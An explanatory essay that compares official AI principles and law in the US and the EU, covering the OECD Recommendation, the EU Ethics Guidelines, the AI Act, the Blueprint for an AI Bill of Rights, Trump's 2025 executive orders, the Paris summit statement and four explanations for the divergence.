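# How US and European official AI principles diverged despite shared Western values

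## What the European and American principles say

Official AI principles are statements by a government or public body of the values AI should respect, whether or not they are binding. In May 2019, the United States and most member states of the European Union adopted the same short list of principles. By 2025, the EU had turned its principles into binding law, while the United States had set aside a list the White House published in 2022 and refused to sign a joint statement at an AI summit in Paris. The disagreement could be about values, law, or only who governs.

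### The values both sides endorsed

The shared list is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States and 22 of the EU's 27 states. OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20 economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The Recommendation is not legally binding and carries no penalty. According to the OECD, governments that adopt a recommendation make a political commitment to it, and other members expect them to do their best to follow it.

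Officials who speak of shared Western values in AI policy usually mean human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The second of the five OECD principles covers all three and applies to everyone who builds or runs an AI system. It spells these values out in a longer list that includes dignity, privacy, equality, social justice and labour rights. The Recommendation does not define these terms, so two governments can both endorse "fairness" without agreeing on what a fair hiring test looks like. The other principles are more practical. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge a result that harms them, systems should be safe and secure, and someone should be accountable for how they work.

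The aims of the first OECD principle, on inclusive growth and well-being, include reducing economic, social and gender inequalities and "protecting natural environments". The United States endorsed those words in 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency. In May 2024 the OECD Council, on which the United States sits, added to the principles an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and a passage on misinformation that AI amplifies.

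Agreeing to this list did not commit anyone to a particular kind of law. Many of the duties call only for measures that suit the context and the state of the art, and the Recommendation advises governments to adapt their rules "as appropriate" while encouraging innovation and competition. A government can therefore reasonably claim to follow it whether it passes a strict AI statute or none at all.

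### The European Guidelines

The EU already had its own list by then. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from academia, industry and civil society, according to *Towards a responsible innovation*. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final text (the Guidelines) on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group's members were independent experts, but the Commission presented their work in its own communication the same day, which gave the Guidelines official standing but not legal force.

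The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It left lawfulness to existing law and wrote guidance on the other two components. The ethical component covers values that should hold even where the law has not caught up with the technology. Robustness is social as well as technical, because a well-meant system can still do harm (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

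Below the components, the expert group set out four ethical principles derived from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result. The principles can conflict. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) gives the example of facial recognition, which may reduce crime while it limits privacy and liberty. The expert group wanted developers to acknowledge such trade-offs and reason them through, but it allowed no one to trade human dignity against anything else.

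The group then turned the four principles into seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can override a system, or decide not to use it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and also check its quality.
- Transparency: decisions are traceable and explainable, and users know that they are dealing with a machine.
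- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and consult the people affected.
- Societal and environmental well-being: systems benefit all human beings, including future generations, and developers consider the environment and other living things.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

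To make this usable, the group drew up a checklist, tested it with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and released the final version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) go through the questions themselves.

Gasparotti and Hoffmann, of the German think tank cep, judged the Guidelines too vague to implement directly. They argued that requiring safety without setting a standard for it encourages companies to play down their risks and then meet a minimum of their own choosing. They also found "societal well-being" unclear, and asked whether it increases if software interviews people more fairly than human resources managers do, but some of those managers lose their jobs. The criticism is fair, though it applies to nearly any text of this kind. Gasparotti and Hoffmann also thought the seven requirements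 would make a good frame for more precise rules, and the EU later used them that way.

### The American Blueprint

Three and a half years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published the American counterpart, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), here called the Blueprint. The office had announced in 2021 that it would develop a bill of rights for a world full of AI, and it then spent a year holding panels and listening sessions and collecting written comments. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, the officials who presented the Blueprint, reported hearing from hundreds of people, including high school students and chief executives, and said nearly all of the people they heard from wanted clear federal guidelines.

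The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights presents its five principles as things people should be able to count on, and most of the sentences that introduce them begin with "you". The first is protection from unsafe or ineffective systems, which calls for testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. The second is protection from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system, without justification, treats people in a protected group worse or gives them worse results. Designers and users of a system should test for such disparities and, where possible, publish the results. The third is data privacy. The fourth is notice and explanation, so that people know when an automated system is in use and how it reached its result. The fifth is a human alternative, so that people can opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a mistake.

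The American Blueprint uses different vocabulary from the European Guidelines. The Guidelines rest on human dignity and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, while the Blueprint rests on civil rights, which its foreword calls "foundational American principles." The foreword also ties the five principles to President Biden's orders on racial justice and equal opportunity. The next administration set the Blueprint aside.

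The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has even less legal weight than its title suggests. According to the disclaimer on its second page, it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no enforceable rights, changes no existing statute, and restricts no lawful activity of the police or the intelligence services. It also does not determine the US position in any international negotiation. At the end of 2022, the United States and the EU therefore each had a non-binding list of principles with much the same content, and the large difference in legal force came later with the AI Act.

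### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's AI law, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties vary with the risk of each use. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators around the world have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules. The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the first recital, reproduced from EUR-Lex in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), one of the law's aims is to set uniform rules so that member states do not split the market with laws of their own. Another is to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, among which the lawmakers counted democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

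Outright bans are at the top of the scale. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists ten banned practices. Eight, including social scoring, have been banned since February 2025, and two since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council added the two newer bans through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

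High-risk systems are AI systems in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

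Article 50 imposes transparency duties on some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates these duties from 2 August 2026, though older systems had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their makers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" have further obligations. The large majority of AI systems fall into none of these groups and face almost no duties.

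Fines follow the same order. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for makers of general-purpose models, which the Commission itself can fine.

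### From the Guidelines to the Act

The EU's AI Act draws explicitly on the Guidelines. *Recital 27*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, names the expert group and repeats its seven requirements, which it calls non-binding principles. The European Commission's *Recital 7* says the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. But the Act does not make all seven requirements binding. Under *Article 95*, the EU's AI Office and the member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct, whose suggested contents include other applicable parts of the Guidelines and measures to reduce AI's environmental impact. The recital quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter X* also lists inclusive and diverse design among the voluntary measures.

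The table matches the three texts. The fit is approximate, since one article often serves several requirements.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest principle in the Blueprint | Main articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | 14 (human oversight), 26 (duties of deployers) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safe and effective systems | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, security) |
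| Privacy and data governance | Data privacy | 10 (data governance); EU data protection law covers privacy |
| Transparency | Notice and explanation | 13 (instructions), 50 (disclosure and marking), 86 (explanation) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Algorithmic discrimination protections | 10 (checks for bias); inclusive design is voluntary under 95 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | 95 (voluntary codes) |
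| Accountability | No separate principle; reporting recurs under all five | 11 and 12 (documentation, logs), 99 (fines) |

Five of the seven rows have a clear American counterpart. The counterpart to accountability is scattered, and societal and environmental well-being has none. The Blueprint mentions the safety of a person's community, but its five principles contain nothing on the environment, future generations or the effects of AI on society at large. This difference in content is real but smaller than it looks, because the United States had accepted "protecting natural environments" in the OECD text, and the EU left the same requirement largely voluntary when it wrote the AI Act. The Blueprint goes further than the Act on one point, since it includes an opt-out in favour of a human, a right the Act does not give individuals.

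### One rejected applicant, three texts

Suppose a company uses software to read CVs and rank the applicants. The software places one applicant below the cut-off, and the company sends a rejection.

Under the Guidelines, the applicant could expect the employer to disclose the software's part in the decision, explain the result as far as possible and offer some form of redress. The vendor should have checked the tool for unfair bias before selling it. If the company refuses to do any of this, the Guidelines provide no penalty and no office to take a complaint.

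The Blueprint is more specific, because it treats employment as a sensitive area. The applicant could ask the employer for a plain explanation of how and why the software produced the result, and for a person to reconsider it. Refusing has no consequence under the Blueprint either. But US anti-discrimination law applies regardless, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy noted in the text that algorithmic discrimination may already be illegal. For example, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even when they use software to sort applicants. An applicant who suspects discrimination can go to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and then to court. That law offers little help to someone who only wants to know why they were rejected.

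Once the high-risk rules apply, the software will very probably count as a high-risk system under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. Involving a recruiter in the decision does not by itself change that, according to the draft Commission guidelines described in McCann FitzGerald's *EU AI Act*. The applicant's main claim comes from the European Commission's *Article 86*. If a decision made using the system significantly affects someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. The claim is against the employer, as deployer, not the vendor.

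Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that if the employer refuses to explain, the applicant can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. *Article 99* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching deployers' duties under Article 26, including the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. It does not list Article 86 among the breaches that carry these fines, so the penalty for admitting to using the software but refusing to explain depends on national rules.

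The right will probably add little in practice, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. The Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) is more hopeful. Its manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both views can be correct, because an explanation does not give the applicant the job but may supply the evidence for a discrimination claim.

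A US company that uses such a tool on candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to the Act, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. It could owe an explanation to an applicant in Lyon but, under the Blueprint alone, owe nothing to an applicant in Ohio assessed with the same software. Both applicants could still sue over discrimination.

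## The American reversal of 2025 and the refusals in Paris

The Blueprint was not binding in its first year. President Biden partly changed that on 30 October 2023 with an executive order, an instruction to the federal government that a later president can revoke. The order, published by the White House as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies work, to write minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, OMB had to draw them from the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suggested practices included checking data quality, assessing and reducing "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination", telling people that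 AI is in use, and having a human reconsider adverse decisions. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results for powerful systems with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

### The orders of January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump justified the list as a whole, attacking diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation.

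Trump issued the replacement three days later. In the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he declared that the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, and senior advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. This second order is easy to confuse with the first because it also refers to revoking AI policies. In a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, the White House (2025) confirmed that the order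 of 20 January had revoked Biden's.

### What happened to the Blueprint

Trump removed most of what gave the Blueprint weight, though he never revoked the document itself. It was a white paper that disclaimed being government policy, so there was nothing to revoke, and none of the orders described here mentions it. Revoking Biden's order ended the instruction to derive agency practices from the Blueprint, and the review that followed covered the rules OMB had already written. The list of 20 January also cancelled the 2021 order on racial equity that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had cited in the Blueprint's foreword.

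*On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025) reports that the Blueprint also disappeared from the White House website on 20 January. This is weak evidence of hostility, because an outgoing president's whole website moves to the National Archives, where the Blueprint remains under a notice calling it historical material "frozen in time". The same article credits the Blueprint with a profound influence on state and local laws, which a president cannot cancel by revoking a federal order.

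When Trump repealed Biden's order, Alondra Nelson, one of the officials who had presented the Blueprint, accused him of creating chaos for the people who develop and deploy AI (Center for American Progress, *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). The two sides thus disagreed even about whether the old rules had hindered or helped business.

### The order against disparate impact

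In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order on disparate-impact liability, the legal idea behind much of what the Blueprint calls algorithmic discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. An example is a strength test that far more women than men fail, although nobody designed it to exclude women. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991.

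In the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), Trump argues that the law should guarantee "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". He objects that if unequal results create a presumption of discrimination even where nobody intended any, employers will protect themselves by considering race when they hire, which civil rights law is supposed to prevent. They will also give up useful tests, and some applicants will miss jobs that suit them. The main reply is that unequal results do not settle a case. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that employers are not liable if business necessity justifies the policy. This undercuts Trump's description of the presumption as "near insurmountable", although an employer with a good test may still have to pay lawyers to defend it.

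A president cannot repeal Title VII, but Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules. He gave the attorney general and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission 45 days to reassess their pending cases, and told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides similar state rules.

The April order matters a good deal for AI, though it never mentions it. Software that ranks CVs has no intentions, so comparing its results across groups is often the only practical way to show that it discriminates. The rejected applicant in Ohio could still sue on that basis, but could no longer expect much help from the federal commission.

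### Two meanings of "bias"

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, and Trump signed an order on what he called "woke" AI. The plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The White House plan also called for the government to buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas".

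The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) restricts which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, federal agencies may buy. The models must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only example given of such dogmas is diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

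The earlier texts used "bias" to mean unfairness toward particular groups. The Guidelines treat unfair bias as a problem because it can lead to prejudice against such groups and marginalize them. The Blueprint's corresponding phrase is "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" in protected groups. Testers look for this kind of bias by comparing how a system treats different groups, whereas they look for the kind that Trump's orders mainly target by checking a model's answers for a political slant.

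A system can pass one test and fail the other. A CV-ranking tool can score women lower for no good reason without expressing any political opinion, and a chatbot that lectures its users about politics may treat every group of users alike. Correcting one kind of bias can also look like introducing the other. If an image generator's pictures of doctors are nearly all of white men, adjusting it is a sensible way to reduce a disparity under the Blueprint. But Trump's first example of ideological bias was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because, he said, its developer had put DEI ahead of accuracy. The order also lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that count as DEI when incorporated into a model.

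The older meaning partly survived. Trump also listed "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of DEI, and complained about a model that refused to make images celebrating white people but made them for other races. The Blueprint's definition would cover that complaint because it concerns unequal treatment of groups.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the new rule by arguing that for all Americans to adopt AI, it must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias", according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Trump told his audience more bluntly that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports. A Brookings commentary raised the question of what being free of DEI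 means in practice, since the government surely does not want algorithms that favour discrimination. This is a serious difficulty because deciding that an answer is neutral requires a judgment about the subject, and neutrality matters most on the subjects that people disagree about.

The order is narrower than the rhetoric around it, covering only models the federal government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private companies offer everyone else. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, its specifications or their evaluations of it. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service.

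### The Paris statement

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The closing text was the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), here called the Paris statement. It covers civil uses of AI only, and it has six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
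- making AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The text sets no penalties and few concrete tasks. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, promised to continue work on risks to "information integrity", and reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. They also called for global reflection on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality and intellectual property.

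Fifty-eight countries had signed the Paris summit statement on 11 February 2025, the day of its release, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The EU and the African Union Commission also signed. After more countries joined, Climate Action counted 61. The list of 58 published with the text by the AI Action Summit (2025) includes all 27 EU members, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China. The United States and Britain did not sign, so the statement did not divide Western democracies from other countries.

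### Washington's case

JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke at the summit that day. He made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). First, American AI will remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wants to be other countries' preferred partner. Second, excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it takes off. Third, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of censorship. Fourth, the administration will pursue growth that favours workers, in which AI makes them more productive instead of replacing them.

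Vance spent much of the speech on the second point. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that a new industrial revolution will not happen if rules deter people from taking risks. He also argued that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often those already ahead, and that small firms suffer most from the cost of compliance. His example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said small firms must pay endless legal costs or risk huge fines, and that some block European users instead.

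Vance closed by using the two sides' shared values to argue for lighter AI rules. He described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. It made him think of the "beautiful civilization" that France and the United States had built together with such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He warned that if the two countries held back on AI because it could be dangerous, they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

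The White House cited the speech in the introduction to its July action plan, right after mentioning the order of 23 January, so the speech was more than a diplomatic performance. In reply to the deregulatory case, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) argues that, compared with Europe, the United States "has little red tape to remove". This is a better answer to the plan than to the speech, whose main targets were European laws. Vance's point about incumbents is only partly right about the AI Act. The Act's extra duties for the riskiest general-purpose models fall mostly on large companies, but a small company that sells hiring software must also meet the high-risk rules.

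### Clauses Washington may have rejected

Washington never published objections to particular clauses, and Reuters reported that it gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign. Any list of the clauses it disliked is therefore an inference from Vance's speech and Trump's January orders.

The promise to keep working on information integrity is the most likely reason for the American refusal. Vance attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for "policing so-called misinformation", and argued that stopping an adult from reading an opinion is quite different from protecting a child online. The words on gender equality and inclusion were at odds with an administration that cancelled equity programmes on its first day in office. The passages on sustainability also fitted poorly with Vance's call for more power plants and his accusation that America's friends were driving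 reliable power out of their countries.

Vance's position conflicts less with the statement's other clauses than it first seems to. He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that help AI develop instead of strangling it, so he probably objected to the kind of governance the summit had in mind, not to international rules as such. He partly agreed with the statement on market concentration, since he too warned against domination by "massive players", though he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Like the signatories, he wanted AI to be good for workers.

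China's signature may have influenced the American refusal to sign as much as anything in the text. Vance warned the audience that partnering with authoritarian regimes never pays off in the long term, but he did not give this as the reason for the refusal.

### London's case

Britain gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports the complaint about governance. The prime minister's spokesperson added that Britain signs only what is in its "national interest" and that it was joining other initiatives at the summit.

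The wording of the Paris statement supports both complaints. The signatories called for dialogue, reflection and coordination but did not settle which body should do what. They praised the earlier safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul but did not mention cyberattacks or AI-assisted weapons.

The main reply to Britain's objection on governance is that more detailed work was going on elsewhere. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of a separate group, describes seven months of meetings between 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations to map the field and find points of agreement. On security, the organisers could answer that earlier summits, including the one Britain hosted, had also kept to civil uses. This answers the objection only in part, because criminals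 can use civil AI to attack a power grid, and a statement on civil AI could have addressed that risk. Britain's objections did not amount to a rejection of the values in the text.

### The European case

European leaders' support for regulation had limits. President Emmanuel Macron argued at the summit that AI needs rules to move forward, but he also promised to simplify Europe's rules and bring them back into line with the rest of the world. He cited the quick rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as a model for getting things done.

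Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI must be safe and have people's confidence. She defended the AI Act as one set of rules for 450 million people, replacing 27 national sets, and argued that safety is in the interest of business. But she accepted that Europe had to cut red tape, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI.

This case is strong because it responds to Vance on his own terms. A company that wants to sell across Europe may well prefer one demanding law to 27 different ones, and customers who trust a product are more likely to buy it. Kratsios later made a similar argument about trust when he defended the order on woke AI. But a single set of rules can still be too heavy, as both leaders partly conceded when they promised to simplify. The EU's later delay to most of the high-risk rules also suggests this.

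The US government now also favours uniform rules, though lighter ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national approach, as Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) describes. The idea had already met domestic resistance. When the July 2025 plan proposed withholding AI-related funding from states with strict rules, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar measure from a major bill. It argued that states need their own laws to protect people from "biased AI systems" in employment, education, health care and policing, using "biased" in its older sense of discriminatory.

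## Four explanations of the split

People who study or contest AI policy have offered four explanations of why Washington and Brussels diverged. The legal explanation is that both sides hold the same values but use different kinds of law. The values explanation is that their values differ, even though they use the same words for them. The party explanation is that the American position depends on which party holds the White House. The interest explanation is that each side pursues other goals, such as profit or stability, and presents them as principles. More than one of these explanations can be true.

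### The same values in different kinds of law

Alex Engler made a detailed case for the legal explanation in *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, which Brookings published while the AI Act was still a draft. Engler compared the draft with the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and found "near perfect overlap" in their principles. All three included accuracy, safety, security, non-discrimination, transparency, explanation and privacy. But Engler found "far more areas of divergence than convergence" in the rules themselves.

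Engler's comparison suggests that much of this difference comes from regulators' powers. The EU was writing a law that would let regulators investigate and fine companies across many uses of AI, while American agencies had to adapt statutes Congress had written for other purposes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could require an explanation when a lender's software refused someone credit, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could require an alternative to AI for disabled job applicants. No agency could enforce all five principles of the Blueprint. On this view, the rejected applicant in Ohio has no right to an explanation because Congress never created that right, not because Americans think applicants don't deserve an explanation.

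A treaty on AI is better evidence, because governments had to bargain over its wording. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, drew up a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it on 5 September 2024.

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* describes a deadlock in January 2024. The United States, with Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to add its companies, and threatened not to sign if it covered companies automatically. The EU wanted it to cover companies unless a state opted out. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global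 AI*, the final text lets each state either apply the treaty's provisions to companies directly or take other measures, the looser option that the United States had argued for.

PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. But the United States would probably not have signed without some such compromise.

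The treaty is still not in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe says the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from its member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state.

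In January 2024, the Biden administration's negotiators would not accept a treaty that automatically bound American companies, even though the administration had published the Blueprint and had just told federal agencies to draw on it. This supports the legal explanation, since the administration accepted the values but resisted the legal form. It also fits the interest explanation, because American companies would have wanted the same thing.

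The US refusal to sign the Paris statement is the hardest event to reconcile with the legal explanation. The statement was not legally binding, so a government that objected only to binding law had no reason to reject it. A defender of the legal explanation can point out that the statement contained commitments, such as the one on information integrity, that went beyond the 2019 principles. But the defender then concedes that the US government disagreed with some of the content.

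The absence of a statute is weak evidence of what Americans value. The United States punishes discrimination under Title VII, and Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law even though members of both parties have proposed one. This weakens a further objection, that a government that fines companies for unfair treatment presumably values fairness more than one that only recommends it. If the legal explanation is right, the United States should keep signing texts that impose no legal duties on companies, whoever is president.

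### The same words for different values

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the best-known version of the values explanation in the book *Digital Empires* (2023). Bradford describes the American model as putting innovation and free markets first, and the European model as driven by rights. Mei and Sag's *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) quotes Bradford's statement that the EU builds its regulation on "fundamental rights and the notion of a fair marketplace".

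The legal scholar James Whitman had drawn a similar contrast in privacy law in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004). He argued that Europeans mainly see privacy as a matter of dignity. In this view, people should have some control over how others see them, and a newspaper or company can take that control away as easily as the police can. Americans, he argued, mainly see privacy as liberty, above all freedom from the state in one's own home.

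Both the Guidelines and the Blueprint include privacy, but Whitman's contrast suggests that readers may expect different things from it. Suppose a company scores job applicants from their social media posts without telling them. Someone who thinks of privacy as dignity will object even if every applicant gets the job, while someone who thinks of it as liberty may worry more if the police buy the scores.

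The two sides also disagree about precaution, the view that a serious possible harm justifies rules before anyone has proved the harm. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are precautionary because providers must meet them before selling a system. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argues against precaution in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. He lists earlier panics over cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, which "have generally not borne out", and warns that rules that slow innovation could let China get ahead.

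Cars are a poor example for Cruz because they have killed many people and governments now require licences, seat belts and crash tests. Cruz could reply that lawmakers wrote better rules once they knew how cars caused harm. Precaution also has supporters in the United States. The Blueprint called for testing before launch, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including some that use AI, before companies may sell them.

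The disagreement over free speech is more fundamental. Brookings explains that large platforms may face fines under the EU's Digital Services Act if their recommendation systems spread disinformation and they fail to reduce the harm. An American government could hardly copy this, because the First Amendment protects most false statements. Vance's attack in Paris on European misinformation rules therefore had a basis in constitutional law as well as party politics.

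The Blueprint is difficult to reconcile with Bradford's contrast. Officials in the United States, which Bradford describes as market-driven, wrote it and asked designers to consider harm to whole communities as well as to individuals. Bradford's defenders can correctly reply that the AI Act became law and the Blueprint did not, but the legal explanation gives a good reason not to judge a country's values by its statutes.

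The values explanation is therefore strongest on speech and weaker on safety and discrimination, where American officials have asked for much the same as Europeans. Values of this kind should last from one administration to the next. If they caused the split, a Democratic president would probably also resist rules on misinformation, and ordinary Americans and Europeans would probably answer survey questions about AI differently.

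### The party in power

The split may simply follow American elections, since a Democratic administration published the Blueprint and a Republican one set it aside. Republicans had objected to the Blueprint well before Trump's return. On 20 January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, who chaired the U.S. House science and oversight committees, complained to the White House of "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy", according to FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework*.

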